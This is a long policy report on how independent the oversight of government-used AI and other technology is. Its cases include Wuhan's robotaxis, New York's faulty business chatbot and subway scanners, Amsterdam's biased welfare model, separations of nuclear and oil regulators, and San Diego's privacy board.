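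Baidu does publish the distance its cars have driven, which had passed 390 million kilometres by 31 October 2026. To check Li's claim, a researcher would also need the number of accidents of each kind, but city rules don't require anyone to publish the individual cases needed to count them. At the national level, the consultation draft of the 2021 trial rules gave a joint mechanism of the three ministries the job of both promoting road tests and releasing information about them. The same ministries ordered the self-reviews.

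Outside catalogues don't supply the missing information. The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms and failures involving AI, has an entry for the Wuhan stoppage based on three reports. Its entry for the 2024 collision is based on one report and describes the robotaxi as "allegedly" involved. A catalogue built from news reports will omit incidents that the news doesn't cover, and it will contain more entries for places where more reporters cover the subject.

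People who complain in public also risk being reported to the police or sued. In May 2024 Apollo Go said complaints that its cars were seriously obstructing traffic were badly at odds with the facts, and it went to the police, according to a summary by the news site DoNews. After the stoppage Baidu reported a campaign of malicious complaints, some of which apparently came from paid online agencies. In July 2026 it sued accounts that had spread audio linking driverless taxis to missing people, according to the technology site TMTPost.

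Baidu has every right to sue over a story like that one, and some of the other attacks may have been equally false. But a passenger with a true complaint can't easily tell whether a court would treat it as a false attack, particularly when the city has published no account to compare it with. If Wuhan had released its findings, both Baidu and its honest critics would have been better protected against rumours.

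Researchers can look for signs of missing reports even without full records, because minor incidents should normally far outnumber serious ones. Suppose two cities each record two serious injuries involving robotaxis in a year, but one records 100 minor incidents and the other records five. Most of the second city's minor incidents probably went unreported. Fisman and Wang used similar reasoning when they checked their results on Chinese workplace deaths against accidents that were too large to hide.

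Another test is to ask who reported each incident first. Most of what the public knows about the Wuhan stoppage came from passengers and other drivers with phones. If an empty robotaxi stops at three in the morning with no other drivers nearby, only the company would know. If nearly all of a city's known incidents took place in daylight on busy roads with passengers aboard, the record is probably missing incidents that nobody outside the company saw.

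China's proposed changes to its traffic law could improve the evidence in individual cases. Under the draft, a company that believes a traffic offence had nothing to do with its self-driving system would have to prove it. The company holds the driving logs, so it would have a reason to hand them over when they support its case. The car industry analyst Xu Zhipeng, quoted by FintecDaily, expects investigators to rely more on such data, since they will need to know whether the system was on, whether it was operating within its intended conditions and how it judged the risk. But a company could still find it cheaper to pay a small fine than to show what its software had done.

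## Audits and interviews on AI that cities run themselves

A company needs a permit to run robotaxis, and officials can refuse it, but a city usually doesn't need anyone's permission to run its own chatbot. Outsiders learn about such systems mostly from auditors, journalists and interviews with city staff, so for each system it helps to ask who evaluated it, whether the evaluator could stop it, and what happened.

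### Toronto's smart district

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public developer set up by the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a "smart" district called Quayside on the city's lakeshore. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google and Waymo, had ideas ranging from self-driving vehicles to large-scale data collection. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau came to the launch, so one of the three governments that owned the developer was already promoting the project.

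The Auditor General of Ontario (2018), who audits public bodies for the province's legislature, examined the choice of Sidewalk Labs a year later. Bidders had six weeks to respond to the tender, and Sidewalk Labs had received more information than its rivals. Ontario also had no policy on smart districts, although the project raised questions about privacy, data ownership and consumer protection that fell to several ministries and city departments. The auditor wanted the province to protect the public interest before anyone made a long-term commitment to the company.

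Waterfront Toronto admitted that it had given Sidewalk Labs information before it published the tender, but called this part of its regular "market sounding process", according to The Logic's *Waterfront Toronto provided information to Sidewalk Labs ahead of Request for Proposals* (2018). In its reply to the audit, Waterfront Toronto (2018) cited a review by a retired judge who had found no unfair sharing of information. A developer can reasonably ask companies what they might build before it writes a tender, but a company that has had those conversations can do much more in six weeks than one that hasn't.

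The auditor had no power to cancel the project. The province responded within days by dismissing three of the directors it had appointed to Waterfront Toronto's board. The project continued for another 17 months, until Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020 (Auditor General of Ontario, *Waterfront Toronto*, 2020). The company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The audit may have made the project harder to carry out, but the company decided to end it.

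Ontario's legislature was even slower to act. Its Standing Committee on Public Accounts held hearings on the audit in December 2019 and issued its recommendations after Sidewalk Labs had left. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Waterfront Toronto* (2022) reports that by November 2022 the responsible bodies had fully carried out 46% of the committee's recommended actions, and that three no longer applied because there was no smart district.

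### New York's business chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, published a plan to promote AI in the city and released a chatbot to help business owners follow city rules. Two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested landlords could turn away tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

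Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, so business owners couldn't rely on it as a guide to the rules. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

The people who commissioned the chatbot thought about mistakes beforehand. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a recorded panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. On the same recording, a contractor, Rakesh Malhotra, praised Kim's team for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and for not using concerns to slow things down. That attitude is useful in a project team as long as someone outside the team can reject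 its plans.

The first official evaluation came more than two years after the launch. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) covered all of MyCity, a city services website that had cost over $100 million and included the chatbot. The auditors found that the chatbot gave different answers to identical questions. It once said it had no information on how businesses should dispose of trash, then gave a detailed reply when the auditors asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer.

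The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate and that about 2.25% of responses got negative feedback. The auditors said that 71% of the feedback was negative. Both feedback figures seem to come from similar counts. In July and August 2025, people asked about 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively, which is 71% of the ratings and 2.3% of the questions. The office's figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, while 71% probably overstates the problem because the people who rate answers are often the annoyed ones. Neither figure is a good measure of how often the chatbot was wrong.

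The dispute over accuracy showed how an office that runs a system and also chooses how to score it can get a better result without cheating. The office had divided the number of good answers by the number of questions its system had recorded, while the auditors divided it by the number people had asked. If people ask 100 questions and the system records 90 and answers 86 of them well, the office's method gives 96% and the auditors' gives 86%. With the auditors' method, the office's own figures for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%, and they still left out answers that the office had marked as having "room for improvement".

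The comptroller is elected separately from the mayor, which gives the audit some independence, but the office is not politically neutral. Brad Lander, the comptroller at the time, had run for Adams's job earlier that year. Still, the auditors based their findings on their own tests and the technology office's records, which readers can judge for themselves.

The audit could only recommend changes, and the office rejected all seven recommendations. One was to red-team the chatbot, which means having testers deliberately search for flaws. The office said it already did this and sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence.

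A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot. He took office in January 2026 with a $12 billion budget gap to close and called the chatbot "functionally unusable". According to The Markup, a member of his transition team had seen the news reports about it and suggested cutting it as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after those reports. Mamdani's government has since begun to adopt AI elsewhere, and he faces calls both to use more of it and to restrict it, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

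### Weapons scanners in the subway

In March 2024 Adams introduced an AI weapons scanner made by Evolv for the New York subway. Fortune (2024) reported that the police would evaluate it themselves in a few stations. Evolv already faced accusations that it had doctored test results to make its scanners look more effective.

The 30-day trial began in late July. The police scanned 2,749 people at 20 stations and found 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News. There were 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%. If every knife set off an alarm, about one alarm in 11 was correct. At the same rate, scanning a million passengers a day would produce nearly 43,000 false alarms a day for officers to check.

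The scanners found no guns, but the trial was too small for that to show they don't work. If one passenger in 10,000 carries a gun, the police would expect about 0.27 guns in 2,749 scans, and even a perfect scanner would find none about three times out of four. To learn whether the scanners detect guns, the police would have needed to send officers through with hidden weapons and count how many were missed. The results they announced didn't include such a test.

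Adams called the trial "very impressive" in late August, before the public had seen any results, according to ArcaMax. The police released their figures in October in a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* points out that the statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the machines needed and how many passengers refused. A city would need those numbers to decide whether the scanners were worth buying.

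The police could have ended the trial early, but they were testing equipment that the mayor who appointed their commissioner had called a game-changer. By October they had not signed a contract with Evolv, and the city's Department of Investigation was looking into the trial. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, settled a case accusing Evolv of making false claims about what its scanners could detect. The agency had no say in whether New York used the scanners.

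### The welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam tested its system much more carefully. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had made these decisions until then, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes without warning, so a mistaken investigation does real harm.

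The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any score above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member group of welfare recipients and advocates, did not, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The council had already persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. Its members argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.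 The council could only advise, and the city continued. Elected city councillors learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start using it.

By then the city had already found a serious problem. In a first test in 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as Western ones. The developers adjusted the weights of the training examples until the gap had almost disappeared, and then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* dates this pilot from April to July 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* from June to August.)

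In the pilot the bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Part of the explanation is that over half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model's risk estimates were far too high. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with two other news organisations, thinks a higher cut-off for flagging people could have prevented the excess referrals, but the new bias is harder to explain.

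In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Some team members had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Groot Wassink later explained that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with such a large bias. Concern for the city's reputation could act as a check here because the public was likely to find out about the bias. The city had already given journalists the model's code and documents, and opposition councillors could question the alderman in public.

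Stopping the model did not clearly help applicants, though, because the city returned to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. It's also hard to learn this from the city's official entry on the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but after its latest change in September 2025 it still listed fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among the model's advantages, and it didn't give the pilot's results.

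### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether Smart Check was biased depended on how bias was measured. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not need investigation.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
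| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong.

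The city decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear an equal burden of mistaken investigations. That is a sensible choice, but it conflicts with equalising the false discovery rate, which is the false positive share divided by the share flagged, unless the model flags both groups equally often. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% for both groups while still flagging 35% of Dutch and 53% of non-Dutch applicants, 43% of the flagged Dutch applicants would have been flagged wrongly, compared with 28% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants.

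The table also implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were labelled as needing an investigation. Those labels came from the city's own investigators. If the investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the gap would come from them and not from the applications, and no calculation using the same labels could reveal it.

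An evaluator's choice of measure partly determines the result. Lighthouse Reports found that parents caring full-time for children were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and that the city's correction made this worse. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. This is a good reason to let an outsider choose some of the tests, even when the city's own tests are honest.

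### Hangzhou's City Brain

Hangzhou and Alibaba, a technology company based there, began building City Brain in 2016. The system uses data from cameras and other sensors to manage traffic, and the city has since extended it to other public services. A city regulation in force since March 2021 promotes its use in running the city. Hangzhou therefore both promotes and uses City Brain, and an official who concluded that part of it didn't work would be arguing against a system that local law promotes.

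Alibaba has credited City Brain with moving Hangzhou from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. Alibaba owns AutoNavi, a mapping company that publishes one of the main Chinese congestion rankings. A city can move down such a ranking because it opened new metro lines or because traffic got worse elsewhere, so the change in rank doesn't show how much City Brain contributed.

A better test would be to switch the system on at randomly chosen junctions and compare journey times there with those at the other junctions. For ambulances, hospital arrival records would be more reliable than the company's figures. The evaluator would also need guaranteed access to the city's data and permission to publish a disappointing result.

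### Who could stop each system

| System | Who evaluated it | Could they stop it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto's smart district | The provincial auditor | No | The company withdrew in 2020 |
| New York's chatbot | Journalists, then the city comptroller | No | A new mayor removed it in 2026 |
| New York's subway scanners | The police who ran the trial | Yes, but under the mayor who had promoted it | No contract by October 2024 |
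| Amsterdam's welfare model | The city's own team and advisers, then journalists | No, they could only advise the alderman | The alderman stopped it in 2023 |

The outside evaluators could all publish their findings, but a politician or a company made the final decision on whether to shut a system down. Groot Wassink is the only person in the table who stopped a project from within the same administration. It was still a pilot, which made it much easier to end than a service people relied on.

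New York's technology office could reject every audit recommendation because the mayor supported the project, which suggests limits to what audits can achieve. The auditors may still have influenced the outcome by making the chatbot embarrassing to defend, but Mamdani's spokesperson credited the journalists.

### How American cities buy AI

Most cities don't build their own AI, so their main chance to refuse a bad system comes when they buy it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and checked them against the cities' handbooks, contracts and AI policies when they could get them.

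In a full tender, a city describes what it needs, companies submit proposals, and a committee scores them and negotiates a contract. Cities often acquire AI without most of these steps. Employees can buy cheap tools with a city credit card, use a free service, accept a donation or join a contract that another government has already signed. A supplier may also add AI features to software that the city already uses. An IT director told researchers that for small purchases, nobody at the centre could see what departments were doing.

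A free AI tool can leak residents' data or give them bad advice, so a low price is no longer a sensible sign of low risk, as it was when cities mostly bought pencils and school buses. Suppliers can also benefit from tools they give away. Palantir, a data analysis company, once donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans, and in China police contracts have helped suppliers develop commercial products.

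Some cities have added a separate AI review, but the reviewers often can't refuse a purchase. In one city that required the reviewers' approval, an IT director whom the researchers call Rebecca turned down a supplier that refused to say how well its model performed. In cities that didn't require approval, purchases often went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

Johnson and colleagues also found that cities usually had to sign a contract before they could try a system, and several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. Some suppliers would not share accuracy figures for different groups of people. The maker of a gunshot detector gave one city no evaluations and no advice on how to do them, so staff created their own measures. About a third of the employees thought monitoring should be the supplier's job, which would save the city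 work but leave the company judging its own product.

The study explains how a refusal can fail, but not how often this happens. The researchers conclude from interviews, not a count of purchases, that cities acquire most AI outside formal tenders. The sample also leans towards large cities, which are more likely to have a privacy office or an AI specialist. Employees in the smaller cities more often felt out of their depth, so reviews are probably weaker in the many small towns the study doesn't cover.

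### What Amsterdam's officials think of outside oversight

Between May and September 2022, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI (*Contestable Camera Cars*, 2023). They chose the first five and asked them to suggest others. Each interviewee watched a two-minute film about an imaginary car that photographs rubbish in the street. In the film, residents challenge the system's mistakes and the city corrects them. The researchers then asked what would make this difficult in practice.

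Amsterdam uses camera cars to enforce parking rules, with only limited human review. When the software finds a car parked without payment, an employee of the company that runs the system for the city looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. Drivers can see the photographs online and appeal, which gives them a better chance of catching a mistake than most people have when an algorithm makes a decision about them.

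Outside oversight was the only subject that all 17 interviewees raised. Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission must review any system that handles personal data or that the city considers high-risk. This review is the closest thing the city has to a permit for its own AI, though the commission only advises the city's executive. Auditors and the city ombudsman can also examine systems, but many of these bodies respond to incidents and can't open investigations on their own initiative, so a system that makes small mistakes nobody complains about could run for years without being investigated.

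Some interviewees also thought that outside reviewers lacked expertise. They gave the example of a council that had advised against using AI to assess welfare applications, almost certainly the Participation Council in its review of Smart Check. An official who had worked on the proposal felt that the council hadn't fully understood it, despite a great deal of explanation. A year later, the pilot produced the kind of discrimination that the council's members had feared. They may not have understood the model in detail, but they knew how investigations affect people, and the experts who approved the project did not foresee the discrimination.

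Sixteen of the 17 raised democratic control, and several wanted the city council to debate the use of AI before the executive went ahead with it. They also admitted that the aldermen who commission AI often know too little to discuss it, and that the developers who do know enough aren't accountable to voters. Contracts made this worse because they typically run for three years, and the city can't add conditions until the next tender.

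Ten of the interviewees worked in urban innovation and research, so the study mostly records the views of people who develop new systems. It probably presents oversight as more of a technical problem than a welfare recipient would. The civil servants' accounts are more credible, though, because they were willing to criticise their own city.

### Why audits reach the most willing cities

Amsterdam is the best-documented of these cases partly because the city wanted outsiders to examine its model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the city immediately handed over everything the reporters requested, while it was confident that the model was fair. Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year for similar documents in other investigations. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and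 France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Audits distort the overall picture when careful cities are more likely to grant access. Suppose 100 cities each use one welfare model. Twenty cities are careful, and four of their models are seriously biased. The other 80 are careless, and 40 of their models are biased. If auditors get access to 15 careful cities and 10 careless ones, they would expect to find three biased models in the first group and five in the second, or 32% of the cities they audited. The figure for all 100 cities is 44%. Careful cities would also look worse than they are, because they would account for three of the eight known biased models but only four of all 44.

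Amsterdam published its failure and became a warning to others, while a city that never tested its model has no bad results to publish. A city official might conclude from this that openness isn't worth the embarrassment.

Audits that follow scandals or public concern bias the evidence in the other direction, toward failures. New York's comptroller audited a project that had already cost $100 million and produced bad headlines, and Ontario's auditor examined one that had worried the public. New York's chatbot gave illegal advice, but that does not show that most city chatbots do. Auditors are least likely to examine systems that have drawn little attention in cities that would rather not be questioned.

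Interview studies have the same weakness. Seven of the eight cities that Johnson and colleagues invited agreed to take part, but the researchers had started with people they knew in four cities and asked them for contacts elsewhere. Many cities also required staff to get permission before they could talk. Officials hiding a bad system were probably never invited.

Even in Amsterdam, outsiders depended on the city. European privacy law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing data on individual applicants, so its reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the reporters had no way to rerun the tests themselves.

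## Attempts to make oversight independent, and their results

Auditors and reporters who examined city AI could usually publish their findings, but a politician or a company decided what happened next. Several national governments have gone further by taking promotion away from the regulator. They mostly did this after a disaster, and it worked much better in some cases than in others.

### Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

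From 1954, the law charged the US Atomic Energy Commission with both building up a civilian nuclear industry and licensing that industry's reactors. By the early 1970s, some of the commission's own safety researchers doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work, and accused it of playing down those doubts. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave development to a new research agency and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

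The new regulator kept most of the old regulatory staff. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator, which was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences. The split may have made more difference after the accident. The regulator kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985, and an agency that also had to expand nuclear power would have had more reason to reopen it sooner.

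Congress and the president have since renewed the pressure on the regulator to help the industry. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required it to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Although promotion and regulation are now in separate agencies, a government that wants more reactors still chooses the regulator's leaders.

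Japan's split went further. Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's owner. In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency. It belongs to the environment ministry, but five commissioners run it independently, and parliament must approve their appointment. The law also restricts its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so inspectors have less reason to please a future employer.

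The authority has used its powers against large companies. It barred Tepco from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from April 2021 to December 2023 because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. When the commissioners voted in February 2023 to let reactors run past 60 years, one of the five, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against and publicly explained why. Outsiders would not learn as much about a police officer's objection in a Chinese joint working group. However, the authority's staff had held undisclosed meetings with the economy ministry about the change in 2022.

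Japan's reform seems to have changed three of the five signs of independence, since the authority has refused an application, suspended an operator and decided when the operator could restart. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the split, because after Fukushima the public would have had little patience with a lenient regulator of any design.

### Aviation and offshore oil

Changing the wording of an agency's mandate does much less than moving people and powers. Until 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. In May that year a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and in October Congress deleted the duty to promote. But the legislators who settled the final text wrote that they intended to address a public perception that the two duties conflicted, not to change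 the FAA's organisation or functions. The head of the agency still has a legal duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

The FAA kept delegating much of its certification work to employees of the aircraft makers. Boeing staff did much of the checking of the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the House of Representatives found in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. The agency had lost its duty to promote aviation more than twenty years earlier, but it still relied on the company for information and labour. Beijing's joint group relied on its authorised third party in much the same way, and changing the wording of the law would not have ended that reliance either.

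The US reorganised its offshore oil regulator, the Minerals Management Service, much more thoroughly. The agency leased the seabed, collected the government's revenue and inspected the rigs. About a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department announced that it would break the agency up (Carrigan 2012, *Structured to Fail?*). Revenue collection had its own office by that October, and a year later leasing and safety went to separate bureaus.

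The agency was itself the result of an earlier split. According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book, the interior secretary created it in 1982 mainly because the US Geological Survey had failed to balance collecting royalties with its scientific work. Politicians approved, and many still praised the agency shortly before the spill. Congress had almost abolished it about a decade after its creation, and the agency helped secure its future by bringing in more money.

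The new safety bureau has had a mixed record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that restructuring had not fixed old weaknesses in how the bureau investigated incidents and enforced its rules. In 2019 the bureau relaxed parts of a well-safety rule it had adopted in 2016 in response to the spill. The pressure to do so came from a new administration that wanted more drilling, not from officials responsible for collecting revenue.

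### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Christopher Carrigan, whose history of the offshore regulator found that industry pressure was only part of its trouble, also tested whether regulators with several jobs generally perform worse. The US government's budget office scored nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of the score that measured, from 0 to 100, whether a programme achieved its goals. He averaged the results for 1,062 programmes within each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money. A separate survey of federal employees measured how many strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals.

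| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and has another mission | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 24% lower than pure regulators and 15% lower than agencies that did not regulate. The Cato Institute's review gives these gaps as 32% and 17%, but those figures are how much higher the other two groups scored. There were only 11 pure regulators, so their average could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Comparing the mixed agencies with all 106 others is more reliable, and shows a gap of 9 points, which would arise by chance less than one time in fifty.

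Carrigan then used a regression to allow for other differences between the agencies:

score = a + μ × (1 if the agency mixes missions, otherwise 0) + δ × (other characteristics) + ε

Here a is a constant, μ is the effect of mixing missions, and ε is everything else. With the agency's budget and political leaning as the other characteristics, μ was about −9.5. It was also about −9.5 when Carrigan compared only agencies within the same department, which rules out differences between departments such as the Treasury and the Department of Education.

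Agencies' political leanings needed attention because George W. Bush's White House had run the scoring. More conservative agencies scored higher, and a difference in outlook as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with 11 extra points, more than the effect of mixing missions. The scores are therefore a rough measure of performance, although Carrigan found no sign that the bias worked against agencies with mixed missions in particular.

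Mixed agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so both sides seem to have suffered about equally. This fits poorly with the theory of workers who have several duties, which predicts that an office with an easily measured mission will neglect its regulation. The scores could hide some neglect, since a programme may meet a goal such as a set number of inspections while its inspectors look less closely.

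The comparison also can't show that splitting an agency would raise its score by 9.5 points, because Congress may have given mixed agencies the harder jobs. Carrigan thinks combining roles can still be better in some cases, for four reasons. Tasks with conflicting goals may still need close coordination. An agency can keep its divisions apart internally, though it then loses some of the benefit of combining them. Politicians and the public may push a regulator in the same direction however it is organized. And changes in the industry or society can ease or worsen the conflict between goals over time.

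The offshore regulator already kept its revenue staff and rig inspectors well apart. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado and the inspectors mostly on the Gulf coast. If the two groups had little contact, moving the revenue staff to another agency could hardly have made inspections stricter.

After the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued that supervising banks gave it knowledge it needed for monetary policy. Critics replied that it might set policy to protect struggling banks that it had supervised badly. Congress kept bank supervision within the Federal Reserve but separated it internally by creating a vice chairman responsible for it, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own head. A city could copy this without founding a new body, by giving its transport department a safety chief whom the industry bureau can't overrule.

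Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. A city that has to both attract and inspect a robotaxi company is in that position. An average over all mixed agencies includes many harmless combinations, so it may understate the harm to performance in such a city. The finding is consistent with Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which grew out of the 2012 dissertation and defends combining roles only in some cases. If a city stopped its transport department from courting companies, the department could still share accident data and engineers with other offices.

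### San Diego's privacy board

Cities have mostly tried advisory boards instead of splitting these roles. San Diego's board grew out of a mistake with streetlight cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras meant to count traffic and find parking spaces. It took the police more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights had cameras. In 2018 they began to use the footage to solve crimes, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant and refugee group opposed to the cameras. After residents found out and protested, the city switched off the whole system in 2020.

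The San Diego City Council then founded a Privacy Advisory Board to advise it and the mayor, and in 2022 it passed a law on surveillance technology, the TRUST ordinance. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) explains that under the ordinance, the police write a policy for each new tool, hold public meetings and write a report on the tool's impact. The board reviews both documents, and the council votes. The council may approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the city will safeguard civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

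According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), city staff can go to the council without the board's advice if the board doesn't act within 90 days. But if the council has not approved an existing tool within four meetings of first considering it, staff have to stop using it. The council also reviews approved tools every year, so a department has to win repeated public votes to keep a system. Under the Chinese rules for self-driving cars, by contrast, a service can continue unless officials act to stop it.

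The city weakened this law before it had fully applied it. More than 300 tools fitted the law's definition, including Google Maps and newsletter software, and Mayor Todd Gloria argued, fairly, that it was too broad. But the council first gave departments three more years to get their existing tools approved, and then in January 2024 voted 6–2 for exemptions that went well beyond newsletter software. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that they covered police databases and the security cameras on city buildings. A late amendment also exempted software that the police use to analyse data from tools already approved or exempt, which is the kind of software most likely to bring AI into police work.

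By then only one technology had gone through the entire process, in eight months, and a seat on the board had long been vacant, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). That July the council filled enough seats for the board to keep meeting (San Diego City Council, *City Council Makes Appointments and Reappointments to the Privacy Advisory Board*, 2024). A council that doesn't like a board's advice can stop it by leaving seats vacant, without abolishing the board.

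Only one technology finished the process, a new set of 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers from the company Flock Safety. These log the plate, make and colour of every passing car in a database that the police can search.

| Date | The board's advice | The council's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reject the cameras and readers | Authorised the cameras 7–2 and the readers 6–3 |
| November and December 2025 | Stop using the readers until the police and Flock fix several problems | Kept the readers, 5–3 |
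| April to June 2026 | Reject the readers until the police carry out its recommendations | Kept the contract |
| November 2026 | No new advice | Ended use of the readers, 7–0 |

In 2023, the members who attended the San Diego privacy board's meeting unanimously recommended that the city reject the police's proposal to buy smart streetlights, though two members who favoured the proposal were absent (OB Rag, *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights*, 2023).

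The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) is a good piece of oversight. It found that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. Nobody in the city seemed to be reading the security audits that Flock supplied, and the latest one did not cover privacy. Outsiders had no practical way to check who had looked at the data on Flock's servers, so the board wanted the company to state in writing that nobody else had. The police credited the license plate readers with helping in 11 homicide cases, but the board pointed out that they did not give the total number of homicides. It also noted that the city employed no professional privacy staff.

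A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice, 10News reported. In December the police chief, Scott Wahl, told the council that the department had worked with the board for months to expand its audits and tighten its rules on sharing data, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). So the board could help improve the system's audits and data-sharing rules, but could not stop its use. In April 2026 the board accepted 53 of the police's 54 tools and refused only the plate readers, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026) show. At the same meeting, members asked about press reports of another Flock product, and the city attorney told them that it was only a trial and not a matter for the board. New York's subway scanners also began as a trial, and a review that exempts trials will miss the period when a city is least committed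 to a tool.

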